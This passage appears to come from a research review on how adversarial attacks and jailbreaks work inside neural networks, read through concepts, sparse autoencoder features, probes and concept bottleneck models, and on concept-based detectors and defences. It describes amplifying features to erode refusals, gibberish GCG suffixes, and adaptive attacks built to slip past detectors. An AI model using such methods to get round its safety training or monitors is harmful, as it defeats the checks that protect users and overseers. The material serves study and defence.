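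The features also account for only part of the model's computation. Transcoders are imperfect, so the graphs include error nodes that supply whatever the features miss. With these nodes, the reconstructed model's predictions diverged from the real model's by 0.0014 on average, where zero means identical. Without them, the divergence was 46.96. Wagle and colleagues present this as proof that the error nodes are necessary. It also means that the features alone don't reproduce the model, and that part of what an attack changes may be in the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The study also counts the features without labeling them.

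In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used named features from published sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features at each of the model's 26 layers. They took 265 harmful prompts from 14 categories and looked for the words in each prompt most closely related to the harm. They then found groups of features active on those words and amplified a few features from each group while the model answered. Another language model rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

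Amplification raised the harmfulness rating in 17.4% of 10,306 trials, compared with 6.0% with harmless rewrites of the same prompts. Of the answers that started at the safest rating, 4.8% rose to one of the two most harmful ratings. The effects were concentrated in the middle and later layers. The same approach had little effect on the larger Gemma-2-9B.

In some cases it is hard to see how a feature's label relates to the category of harm, although Das and colleagues write that most of the features are linked to it. For a prompt about financial crime, three features that worked well when amplified were labeled as "references to weather conditions and forecasts", programming with a graphics library, and mathematical symbols for scales and measurements. For a prompt about self-harm, one of the three labels concerned urban development. Either the labels describe the features poorly, or the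 features affect refusal for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Interference between overlapping directions could cause the latter.

Another possible explanation is that amplifying almost anything disturbs a small model enough to make it refuse less. When Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery added a random vector, two of the four models gave harmful answers to 19% of the requests. The harmless rewrites don't test this explanation, because they change the prompt but keep the features. A control would need to amplify equally active features from unrelated groups. Das and colleagues also started from plain harmful prompts and changed the activations directly, so their result concerns what could break a refusal, which may differ from what an adversarial prompt does.

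### Whether gibberish means anything to the model

A suffix that looks random to people might still activate features with a clear meaning, such as "this is fiction" or "the user has permission". Some evidence suggests that different suffixes have content in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that the changes GCG suffixes cause inside the model form a separate cluster, although every suffix was different and made for a particular request. The vector computed from these changes is also similar enough to the vectors for readable attacks that each can be used to stop the other kind of attack.

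But a shared effect gives the suffixes meaning only in a weak sense. The same algorithm produced them all by keeping whatever lowered the chance of refusal, so we would expect their activations to agree in that respect even if the tokens had nothing else in common. "Less like a request to refuse" describes a suffix's effect on the model, much as "more like a tomato" would in the lemon example.

The dominance scores suggest that the suffixes don't behave like ordinary text with a hidden message, since plain sentences, style instructions and handwritten attacks all had far less influence on the last tokens. A suffix could work largely by outweighing the request, in which case it might not represent any concept. But Ben-Tov and colleagues got similar results when they measured the effect along a single direction, the average difference between successful and failed suffixes. Because many suffixes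 share this direction, it might correspond to a concept that researchers could name.

One could test such a name by splitting the suffix's contribution to the template tokens into features and removing only those that seem to express, say, permission. If this restored the refusals, but removing an equal amount of the remaining contribution did not, the suffix would have a meaning in the relevant sense. If only the total size of the contribution mattered, "crowding out the request" would fully explain the attack without any concept beyond those in the request.

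## When the concept readings themselves can be fooled

When an attack appears to change "sphere" in an image of a lemon, or "harmful" in a request, the evidence is only as reliable as the tool that produced the reading. Researchers fit linear probes, concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders to the activations of ordinary inputs, but attacked inputs can produce activations unlike any of those. A changed reading may then mean that the network's representation of the concept has changed, or only that the tool is unreliable on activations so different from its training data.

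Suppose a layer computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The number $a$ is high for round objects, while $b$ stays within 0.01 of zero for every ordinary photograph. One probe for "sphere" outputs $a$, and another outputs $a + 2b$. Their readings differ by at most 0.02 on ordinary photographs, so testing on such photographs can hardly show which probe is better. If an attack raises $b$ by 1 without changing $a$, the first probe's reading stays the same but the second's rises by 2. Whether the network now represents something round depends on how its later layers use $b$, and neither probe contains any information about that. This problem is in addition to the lemon experimenters' worry that their probes had learned correlated concepts.

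### Concept vectors and their example pictures

To compute a concept activation vector, a researcher needs example pictures of the concept and other pictures to compare them with. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), Brown and Kvinge altered only the examples of the concept, by at most 8/255 per pixel. Altering the pictures of scales made "scaly" seem to matter much less when a network recognised snakes. Altering the pictures of corgis made the same network appear to rely on corgis when it recognised honeycombs. The scores for dumbbells and bubbly textures rose in the same way.

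The classifier and the photographs of snakes and honeycombs were the same before and after, so the tool alone accounts for the change. Brown and Kvinge used 70 different sets of comparison pictures, so the result didn't depend on an unlucky choice of set. The size of the effect varied, and for green snakes the score for "scaly" barely fell at one of the layers. Pictures of stripes altered using one network also made stripes look unimportant for zebras in two networks with other designs, at nearly every layer they checked. Researchers often share and reuse sets of example pictures, so one altered set could distort many later analyses.

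In a related test, random noise did almost as much damage as the attack. Faceted feature visualisation generates a picture that activates a chosen neuron while steering the picture towards a concept. Brown and Kvinge measured the visual distance between sets of such pictures. Two runs with different unaltered examples were 0.26 apart. Results from attacked examples were 1.34 to 1.39 away from those runs, and results from examples with random noise were 1.14 to 1.21 away. The noisy and attacked results were only 0.36 apart. Noise alone can evidently cause most of the damage here, and Brown and Kvinge call the methods brittle. But noise would explain a lost concept better than a gained one, so it probably can't account for the corgis.

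The comparison pictures matter just as much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse the simplest kind of vector, which is the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the others:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{concept}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose pictures of stripes have an average activation of $(3, 1)$ and random photographs have an average of $(1, 1)$. The vector for stripes is the difference, $(2, 0)$. If a researcher instead compares the stripes with images of pure noise, whose average is $(1, 3)$, the vector becomes $(2, -2)$. Suppose also that the "zebra" score rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 1.5 for each unit of the second. Adding $(2, 0)$ to an activation then raises the score by 2, while adding $(2, -2)$ lowers it by 1. Changing only the comparison images has reversed the measured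 effect of stripes on the "zebra" score.

Repeating the analysis with many random sets, as Kim and colleagues do, only partly helps. Schnoor and colleagues derive the random variation in the vector as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{other}}},$$

where each $\Sigma$ describes the spread of one group's activations and each $n$ is its number of pictures. More pictures make this variation smaller. But they don't change the expected vector, which depends on what kind of picture the researcher chose to count as "not stripes".

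Schnoor and colleagues also demonstrate what they call a worst case. Working in the activation space of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they manipulated a concept vector so that the concept seemed to count for or against three classes, as they chose. It remains open whether any collection of real photographs would have so large an effect.

### Sparse autoencoders and single words

Sparse autoencoders don't need example pictures, but their readings can also be unstable. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) changed or added one token in short texts and compared the most active features before and after. It tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests, news headlines, positive and negative sentences, and sentences about art or science.

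On harmful requests to the larger Gemma model, one well-chosen token left only about 20% to 30% of the most active features in place. When the attack tried to imitate the features of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with those features. Li and colleagues could also switch on or off more than 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when they only tried to switch features off. Features with the lowest activations never switched on, probably because nothing activates them.

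The models themselves seemed to change much less. For each kind of text, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share in which the probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. When they asked the models what the altered texts were about, the answers rarely mentioned the new token.

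They conclude that the autoencoder's readings are fragile while the model's representation stays stable. That may be too simple. An autoencoder computes its readings from the activation alone, so the activation must have changed too. The probes show that this change left one broad property intact. But replacing a word in a harmful request can change its subject while the request stays harmful, and many of the detailed features should then change.

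In a milder test, replacing one word with a synonym left 66% to 73% of the most active features in place, so some features change even when the meaning hardly does. But none of the individual features selected for the test switched on or off. The ones selected for switching off had the highest activations, so the synonyms must mainly have affected weaker features. The overlap measure gives a barely active feature the same weight as the strongest, so part of the 30% loss could come from features that were close to zero anyway. Weak features can't explain the effect of the attacks, which did switch off strong ones.

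### Models that answer through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models seem to avoid these problems. Such a model computes a reading for each named concept, $c = g(x)$, and computes its answer from those readings alone, $f(c)$. An attack can change the answer only by changing the readings, and anyone can see which ones changed. Resetting them all to their original values always restores the original answer. An ordinary network does not compute its answer from the readings of a probe or an autoencoder, so the readings and the answer can change for unrelated reasons.

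But the readings are numbers, not yes-or-no judgements, so the answer can change without any concept flipping. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, trained a bottleneck model to classify 15 species of bird using 312 attributes, such as the shape of the beak. Its answer is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights $w_y$ and a constant $b_y$ for each species $y$. The smallest change to the readings that brings species $t$ level with species $y$ therefore has length

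$$\frac{(w_y - w_t)^\top c + b_y - b_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}.$$

For the nearest other species, this length averaged 0.46. A change of that length, spread evenly over 312 readings, would move each one by only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real weights are uneven, so some readings would have to move more. Even so, an attack could flip no concepts and work entirely through slight shifts in hundreds of readings. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same linear argument about pixels.

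Sridhar also proposes a defence, which adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances. At the recommended setting, the average distance was 14.3 and accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The paper's headline figure of more than 4,200 comes from a stronger setting with 61.6% accuracy. That figure can't be the true smallest distance. Every reading is between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 readings can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart, and a model that identifies 15 species this well must give different answers within that range.

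The defence also acts only on the weights that turn concepts into an answer, so it does not make the concept readings steadier when someone changes the pixels. Sridhar's evidence on pixel changes consists of two example photographs.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a bottleneck version of a ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. Using an image generator with its own named concepts, they either varied a picture slightly in random directions or switched randomly chosen concepts between present and absent before generating it. On birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength of both kinds of change, but only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a dataset with ten broad classes, both models almost never changed their answers.

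The number of concepts that flipped in the generator did not fully explain the changed answers. The total shift in the bottleneck model's own readings tracked the changed answers more consistently, as one would expect if a few concepts have large weights and many have almost none. The changes were random, however, so a deliberate attack might behave differently.

### Changing the reading but not the answer

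An attacker may also want to change the explanation without changing the answer. Suppose a classifier gives "curved beak" and "long tail" equal weight in the score for one species. Lowering the beak reading by 0.8 and raising the tail reading by 0.8 leaves that score unchanged. Anyone who looks at the concepts now sees a description of a different bird under the same species name.

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tested such attacks on pixels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits them with the first study of adversarial attacks on bottleneck models. In their example, the reading for bone spurs in a knee X-ray rises sharply while the predicted disease severity stays the same. A doctor who trusted the reading might treat a problem that doesn't exist.

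The table shows how often they could erase a concept without changing the answer. The X-ray concepts have no simple "absent" value, so erasing one means shifting its reading by more than a set amount.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and answer together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then answer | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Concepts first, then both | 51% | 59% | 54% |
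| Concepts first, then both, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4%, so the damage comes from targeting the concepts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that concepts are easier to erase when the model learns them together with the answer, because they are more likely to pick up accidental correlations with it. Adversarial training on the concepts helped a lot but raised the error rate in naming birds from 21% to 28%. The limit on pixel changes for birds was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the 8/255 that Brown and Kvinge used. The success rates would probably be lower with a smaller limit.

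Studies disagree about how robust bottleneck models are partly because of the difference between the two kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that one earlier study found these models more robust because it looked at the final answer, while Sinha and colleagues looked at the concepts. An attack can leave a model's answer unchanged and still make its concept readings wrong.

### Four checks on a changed reading

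One way to check a sparse autoencoder is to test whether the attack still works when the model runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, as Stevinson and colleagues did with CLIP. Li and colleagues don't include this test in their main experiments, so it is unclear whether the features that changed in the language models carry information the models use. Probes and concept vectors don't reconstruct activations, so they can't be checked this way. The check is unnecessary for concept bottleneck models because they make their predictions from the concepts themselves.

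Random noise is a useful control. If it moves a reading about as far as the attack does, the change is probably a response to unfamiliar input in general. Brown and Kvinge ran this control, although they altered the example pictures and not the picture under study. Stevinson and colleagues included it in their CLIP analysis, but Gorton and Lewis did not when they counted active features. The synonym test is a similar control for text. Noise that matches the attack's size in pixels is a fairly lenient control, since an attack's effect grows from layer to layer and the effect of noise probably grows less. A stricter control would add enough noise to move the layer's activation as far as the attack does.

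Agreement between two tools is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Schnoor and colleagues show that FastCAV, a newer kind of concept vector, is exactly half the difference between the averages of two groups of pictures when the groups are the same size. Ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, gives nearly the same vector when its penalty on large weights is strong. The three methods would therefore agree about an attacked picture even if they were all wrong. Brown and Kvinge's altered examples misled two methods that look quite different, but both rely on a linear classifier fitted to the same examples. Li and colleagues' probes were closer to independent because they had their own labels and training, and they did disagree with the autoencoder.

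Interventions can test whether a concept reading is named correctly or whether it affects the model's answer. To test the name, researchers change a single attribute of the input and check whether the reading changes with it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match autoencoder features to human-labelled concepts, then test the matches by changing specific attributes. They find that features from larger dictionaries can track these changes less well. Enlarging the dictionary is the obvious way to capture a missing concept, but it may make the named readings less trustworthy.

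One can test a concept's role in the answer by resetting it, as in the test proposed for the lemon. Arditi and colleagues intervened on the refusal direction, but none of the image studies using probes, matrix factorisation or autoencoders reset a named concept. Sridhar's distances amount to an intervention calculated from the weights, but it acts on all the readings at once.

A reset can mislead if the probe is faulty. In the example with $a$ and $b$, suppose the rise in $b$ turned "lemon" into "tomato". Resetting the faulty reading, $a + 2b$, means moving the activation back along the probe's direction, $(1, 2)$, until the reading has dropped by 2. This lowers $a$ by 0.4 and $b$ by 0.8, which undoes most of the attack, so the answer may well return to "lemon". A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the attack had worked by making the lemon look round. Changing the shape of fruit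 in ordinary pictures would not reveal the mistake, because $b$ stays near zero in all of them.

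## Detecting and blocking attacks with concepts

A defence can test an explanation of an attack. If the attack works by changing certain concepts inside a network, monitoring those concepts should reveal it, and suppressing the changes should stop it. Neither should cause many errors on ordinary inputs, because the defence acts only on what the attack uses.

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expressed the most ambitious hope of this kind in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that developers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works, but that if they could look inside the models, "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". Blocking all jailbreaks would require a defence that stops both existing attacks and adaptive ones, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

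### Watching for unusual readings

The simplest detector needs no attacked examples.

1. Run many clean inputs through the network and record the concept readings.
2. Reduce each input's readings to one number that measures how unusual they are, and set a threshold that only a small share of clean inputs exceed, such as 1%.
3. Flag any new input whose number exceeds the threshold.

The lemon experimenters' idea of looking for disagreement between early and late probes is one way to choose the number.

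Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose 100 pictures in a million are attacked and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 clean pictures, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, use uncertainty as the number. They train a sparse autoencoder in which some directions stand for concepts chosen beforehand, such as "beard", and treat each reading $s$ as the probability that the concept is present. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

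$$-s \ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s),$$

which is 0.06 for a reading of 0.99 and 0.69 for a reading of 0.5. On photographs of faces, a one-step attack raised the average entropy in the fourth layer of a vision transformer from 0.223 to 0.379. A threshold on this entropy gave an AUC of 0.974. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

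The other results are less clear. In a ResNet-18, faces that the network misclassified without any attack had an average entropy of 0.307, almost as high as the 0.315 for attacked faces. A detector based on that layer would therefore flag many unattacked pictures that are just hard to classify. On ImageNet, the averages at the same layer were 0.185 for clean pictures and 0.186 for attacked ones. With averages this close, the reported AUC of 0.869 is hard to explain unless entropy varies very little between pictures. Ding and colleagues tested detection only against the one-step attack.

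In *Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector*, Li, Tan and colleagues test their detector on a wider range of attacks. They cut clean photographs of each class into patches, group similar patches into concepts, and compute a concept activation vector for each concept. For a new picture, they measure how fast the predicted class's score rises along each vector. A linear classifier then uses these measurements to detect attacks. It is trained on both clean and attacked pictures, so this method needs attacked examples.

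The experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and eight attacks. Six were gradient-based, including PGD, with 50 steps and a maximum change of 1.0 in the $L_2$ norm, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, with 200 steps and a limit of 0.6. The other two were an attack that used only the network's predictions and one that added random black and white pixels.

| Network | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class | Attacked pictures caught, average |
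|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% |

The data contained as many clean pictures as attacked ones, so these figures imply almost no false alarms.

The high accuracy may have a simpler explanation. As Li and colleagues describe the procedure, the concepts come from the picture's true class, while the score comes from the class that the network predicts. For a clean picture of a banana, the detector measures how banana concepts affect the "banana" score. If an attack changes the prediction to "cucumber", the detector measures how banana concepts affect the "cucumber" score. The classifier could do well just by detecting that the two classes differ. In practice nobody would know the true class, so a fair test would have to choose the concepts from the network's prediction alone.

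### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in both studies aimed only to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker also wants to avoid detection. If $D(x')$ is the detector's number for the altered picture and $\tau$ is the threshold, the attacker can minimise

$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; D(x') - \tau\right).$$

The second term is zero whenever the picture's score is below the threshold, so the attacker only has to make the readings normal enough to pass. PGD can minimise this sum directly if $D$ has a usable gradient, as the readings of probes and sparse autoencoders do. Experiments on concept bottleneck models have shown that an attacker can deliberately shift such readings with small pixel changes.

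*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) introduced AmI, an early concept-based detector of adversarial attacks on face recognition. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) explains how it works. AmI looks for neurons that respond to an attribute such as the nose. It replaces the nose in a photograph and records which neurons' activations change, then puts the original nose on other faces and records which neurons' activations stay the same. The neurons that pass both tests are the attribute's "witnesses". AmI then makes a second copy of the network, strengthens the witness neurons in it and weakens the others, and flags a photograph if the two copies identify different people. An adaptive attack later defeated the detector.

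Comparing two copies helps only if an attack on one does not affect the other. An attacker who knows about both can look for a perturbation that makes them produce the same wrong answer, much as Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once.

### Switching off the parts that carry an attack

Suppressing a concept is a stronger test of its role in an error than using it to detect the attack, because a concept can reveal an attack without contributing to the error. The clearest success so far is against written-word attacks on CLIP, such as the "iPod" note on an apple. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how the written word reaches CLIP's answer, then disabled the attention heads that carry it.

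CLIP's image encoder collects information from all the patches of a picture into one summary token, which it uses for classification. Hufe and colleagues trained two probes on this token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually with depth. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved quite suddenly and exceeded 99% accuracy in the last layer.

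To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text. Starting with the heads that had the highest share, they disabled a head's contribution to the summary token if that improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by a percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had not helped. The disabled heads made up at most 10.1% of the total.

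In one of the five CLIP models, the defence raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet classes from 51.9% to 72.2%, recovering nearly three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. The largest drop in any of the tests on ordinary pictures was 1.74 points, on photographs of aircraft. In a model for skin-cancer diagnosis, the same method raised accuracy under attack by up to 19.3 points.

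These ordinary tests don't measure the ability to read, which the defence deliberately damages. Information about the text also remains in the patch tokens, so systems that pass those tokens to a language model may still be vulnerable.

A further experiment by Hufe and colleagues supports the explanation. They varied how much the chosen heads attended to the picture instead of disabling them. The written word's influence rose and fell with that attention. If reducing attention merely disrupted the attack, increasing it would not be expected to make the attack stronger.

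They did not try an adaptive attack, arguing that written words have no gradient to follow. This reason seems insufficient, because an attacker without a gradient could still try many words, fonts, sizes and positions, and keep whichever ones fool the defended model.

Robots offer a harder case. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. An adversarial patch in the camera's view makes these movements go wrong. With a sparse autoencoder trained on clean runs, they looked for the feature whose activation best tracked the patch as it appeared and disappeared. A linear probe decides when a patch is present, and the defence then subtracts part of that feature:

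$$h' = h - \lambda\, a_j v_j.$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's activation, $v_j$ its direction and $\lambda$ the strength, usually 0.2 to 0.3.

When the patch appeared ten times during a task, the success rate of the model $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 26.0% to 32.4% with the defense. When it appeared three times, the rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2%. A second model, SmolVLA, gained 1.4 and 1.0 points in the same two cases. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so chance could easily produce differences of two or three points, and only the first gain is larger than that. Without an attack, $\pi_{0.5}$ was unaffected by the defense, but SmolVLA's success rate fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

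When a patch stayed in view throughout, suppressing the feature lowered the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 12.4% to 9.0%. Suppression should have helped most in this case if the feature caused most of the attack's harm, so the feature may mark the patch's presence without causing much of that harm. The probe has a similar problem, because it flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise but few that contained a plain white or black one. It seems to have learned to detect something closer to noisy texture than to attacks.

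The defence did much better against an unoptimised picture of a robot gripper, raising success from 4.4% to 33.6% with ten appearances. Horiba and colleagues did not test patches optimised against the defended models.

In language models, the corresponding defence is to strengthen refusal. Horiba and colleagues summarise work by O'Brien and others, who amplified refusal-related features in a sparse autoencoder. This made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse on harmless inputs. Using a safety classifier to decide when to intervene reduced this side effect. Horiba and colleagues give no success rates and don't mention any adaptive attack.

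This drawback is unsurprising, since adding the refusal direction made models refuse a question about yoga. *JBShield* (2025) suggests a more selective target. It separates a "toxic" concept, which distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, from a "jailbreak" concept, which distinguishes attacked prompts from plain harmful ones. Its analysis indicates that jailbreaks still activate the toxic concept, but that the jailbreak concept overrides it. A defence could then weaken the jailbreak concept and leave the rest alone. But the difference between attacked and plain prompts includes everything that attacks add to the text, such as role-play, so suppressing the jailbreak concept might also affect people who ask for harmless role-play.

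### Comparison with adversarial training

The table shows the suppression results alongside the CIFAR-10 results that Ilyas and colleagues reported for adversarial training. The tasks and attacks differ, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.

| Defence | Part changed | Success under attack | Success on clean inputs | Attack made for the defended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexify, one CLIP model | Up to a tenth of the attention heads | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | No |
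| Patch-feature suppression, $\pi_{0.5}$ | One feature, when the probe detects a patch | 26.0% → 32.4% | 54.4% → 54.6% | No |
| Patch-feature suppression, SmolVLA | One feature, when the probe detects a patch | 6.2% → 7.6% | 41.4% → 36.6% | No |
| Adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | All the weights | 4.5% → 82.5% | 95.3% → 90.8% | Yes |

Adversarial training gains far more robustness, and does so against an attacker who has access to the defended network, but it reveals much less about the cause. It may change every weight, so researchers then have to work out what the new network does differently. Conflicting measurements of superposition in adversarially trained networks show how hard that can be. Dyslexify identifies a route that the written word takes through the network, but its narrow target limits its use, and nothing in its design would stop PGD.

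Ding and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They measured how much a one-step attack changed the concept readings at each layer, then retrained one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. Retraining layers whose readings changed more tended to improve accuracy on attacked pictures more. In the vision transformer for faces, retraining either of the two layers whose readings changed most raised this accuracy from 70.1% to about 87%, the largest gains from any single layer. Retraining all the layers raised it to 93.3%. Concept readings may therefore help locate a weakness, although retraining a layer changes much more than its named concepts.

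### Defences that work for the wrong reason

Many attacks succeed only narrowly, so a small disturbance can undo them. Suppose an attack moves the margin in favour of the wrong answer from −5 to 0.2. Any disturbance that removes 5% of that 5.2 change, or 0.26, restores the right answer. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation are especially likely to leave such a small margin. Suppressing "sphere" could then correct the lemon's classification even if roundness had nothing to do with the error.

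A defence can reduce the success of attacks on language models without naming any concept. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, without selecting any features to suppress. Across six models, the median success rate of gibberish suffixes from GCG fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, even though the attacker optimised each suffix through the autoencoder. For BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

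The less detail the autoencoder kept, the better it blocked suffixes made for the unprotected model. In Gemma 2 9B, 21.2% of these suffixes worked when about 310 features could be active, and 0.9% when only about 11 could. Ready-made jailbreak prompts were less affected. Their average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic rater, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. One would expect this pattern if the reconstruction mainly damages finely tuned strings of text.

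The disturbance can also damage the model's safety training. When the autoencoder was in an early layer of Gemma, the model answered 12.2% of harmful requests that had no suffix.

The adaptive attack may not have been strong enough either, because the main tests gave it only 500 steps. When Saiyed and colleagues allowed 1,500, the success rate of suffixes optimised through the autoencoder rose from 24% to 64% against the unprotected Llama model. A longer search might also do better against the protected model.

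Something similar happens outside adversarial attacks. When developers train CLIP further for a particular task, it often gets worse on pictures unlike those in the new training set. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) adjust the image encoder's weights but penalise the activation of features that were inactive before. To recognise a fire truck, the network may rely more on "ladder" and less on "red paint", but it should not start using unrelated features.

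They report that this matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and on several kinds of unfamiliar images. They measured robustness to such images rather than to attacks, so they didn't test an adaptive attack. They also found that a plain penalty on any change to the representation, which doesn't use the named features, recovers most of the robustness, though the named features give more control over what changes.

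Suppressing features can stop a jailbreak simply because it disturbs the model, and the best way to check for this is a random-feature control. Suppose suppressing five features that seem to express "permission" cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 20%. The researcher then suppresses many random sets of five features instead. If the success rate stays at 50% or more, the choice of features matters. If it also falls to about 20%, the original drop is not evidence that the jailbreak depends on "permission".

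The random vectors that Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery subtracted were a similar control. They stopped a good share of the attacks, but far fewer than the attack vectors did, so disturbance alone can't explain the effect.

Horiba and colleagues ran the control with random features. Their selected feature gave the highest success rate, while some random features helped less and others did harm. This supports their choice, but the comparison may have been too easy. Their autoencoder for $\pi_{0.5}$ allows only 12 of its roughly 2,000 features to be active at once. Most random features would be inactive at any given moment, so suppressing them would change nothing. A fairer control would use features that are active during the attack and scale each intervention to move the activation by the same distance.

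An adaptive attack can then test how much of the explanation is right. For the lemon, one could hold "oval" and "sphere" at their original values and run PGD again to find the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produces "tomato". If the attack needs a much larger $\varepsilon$ than when random features are held fixed, the two concepts were important to it. If it succeeds at almost the same $\varepsilon$, they were only one of many ways to cause the same error.
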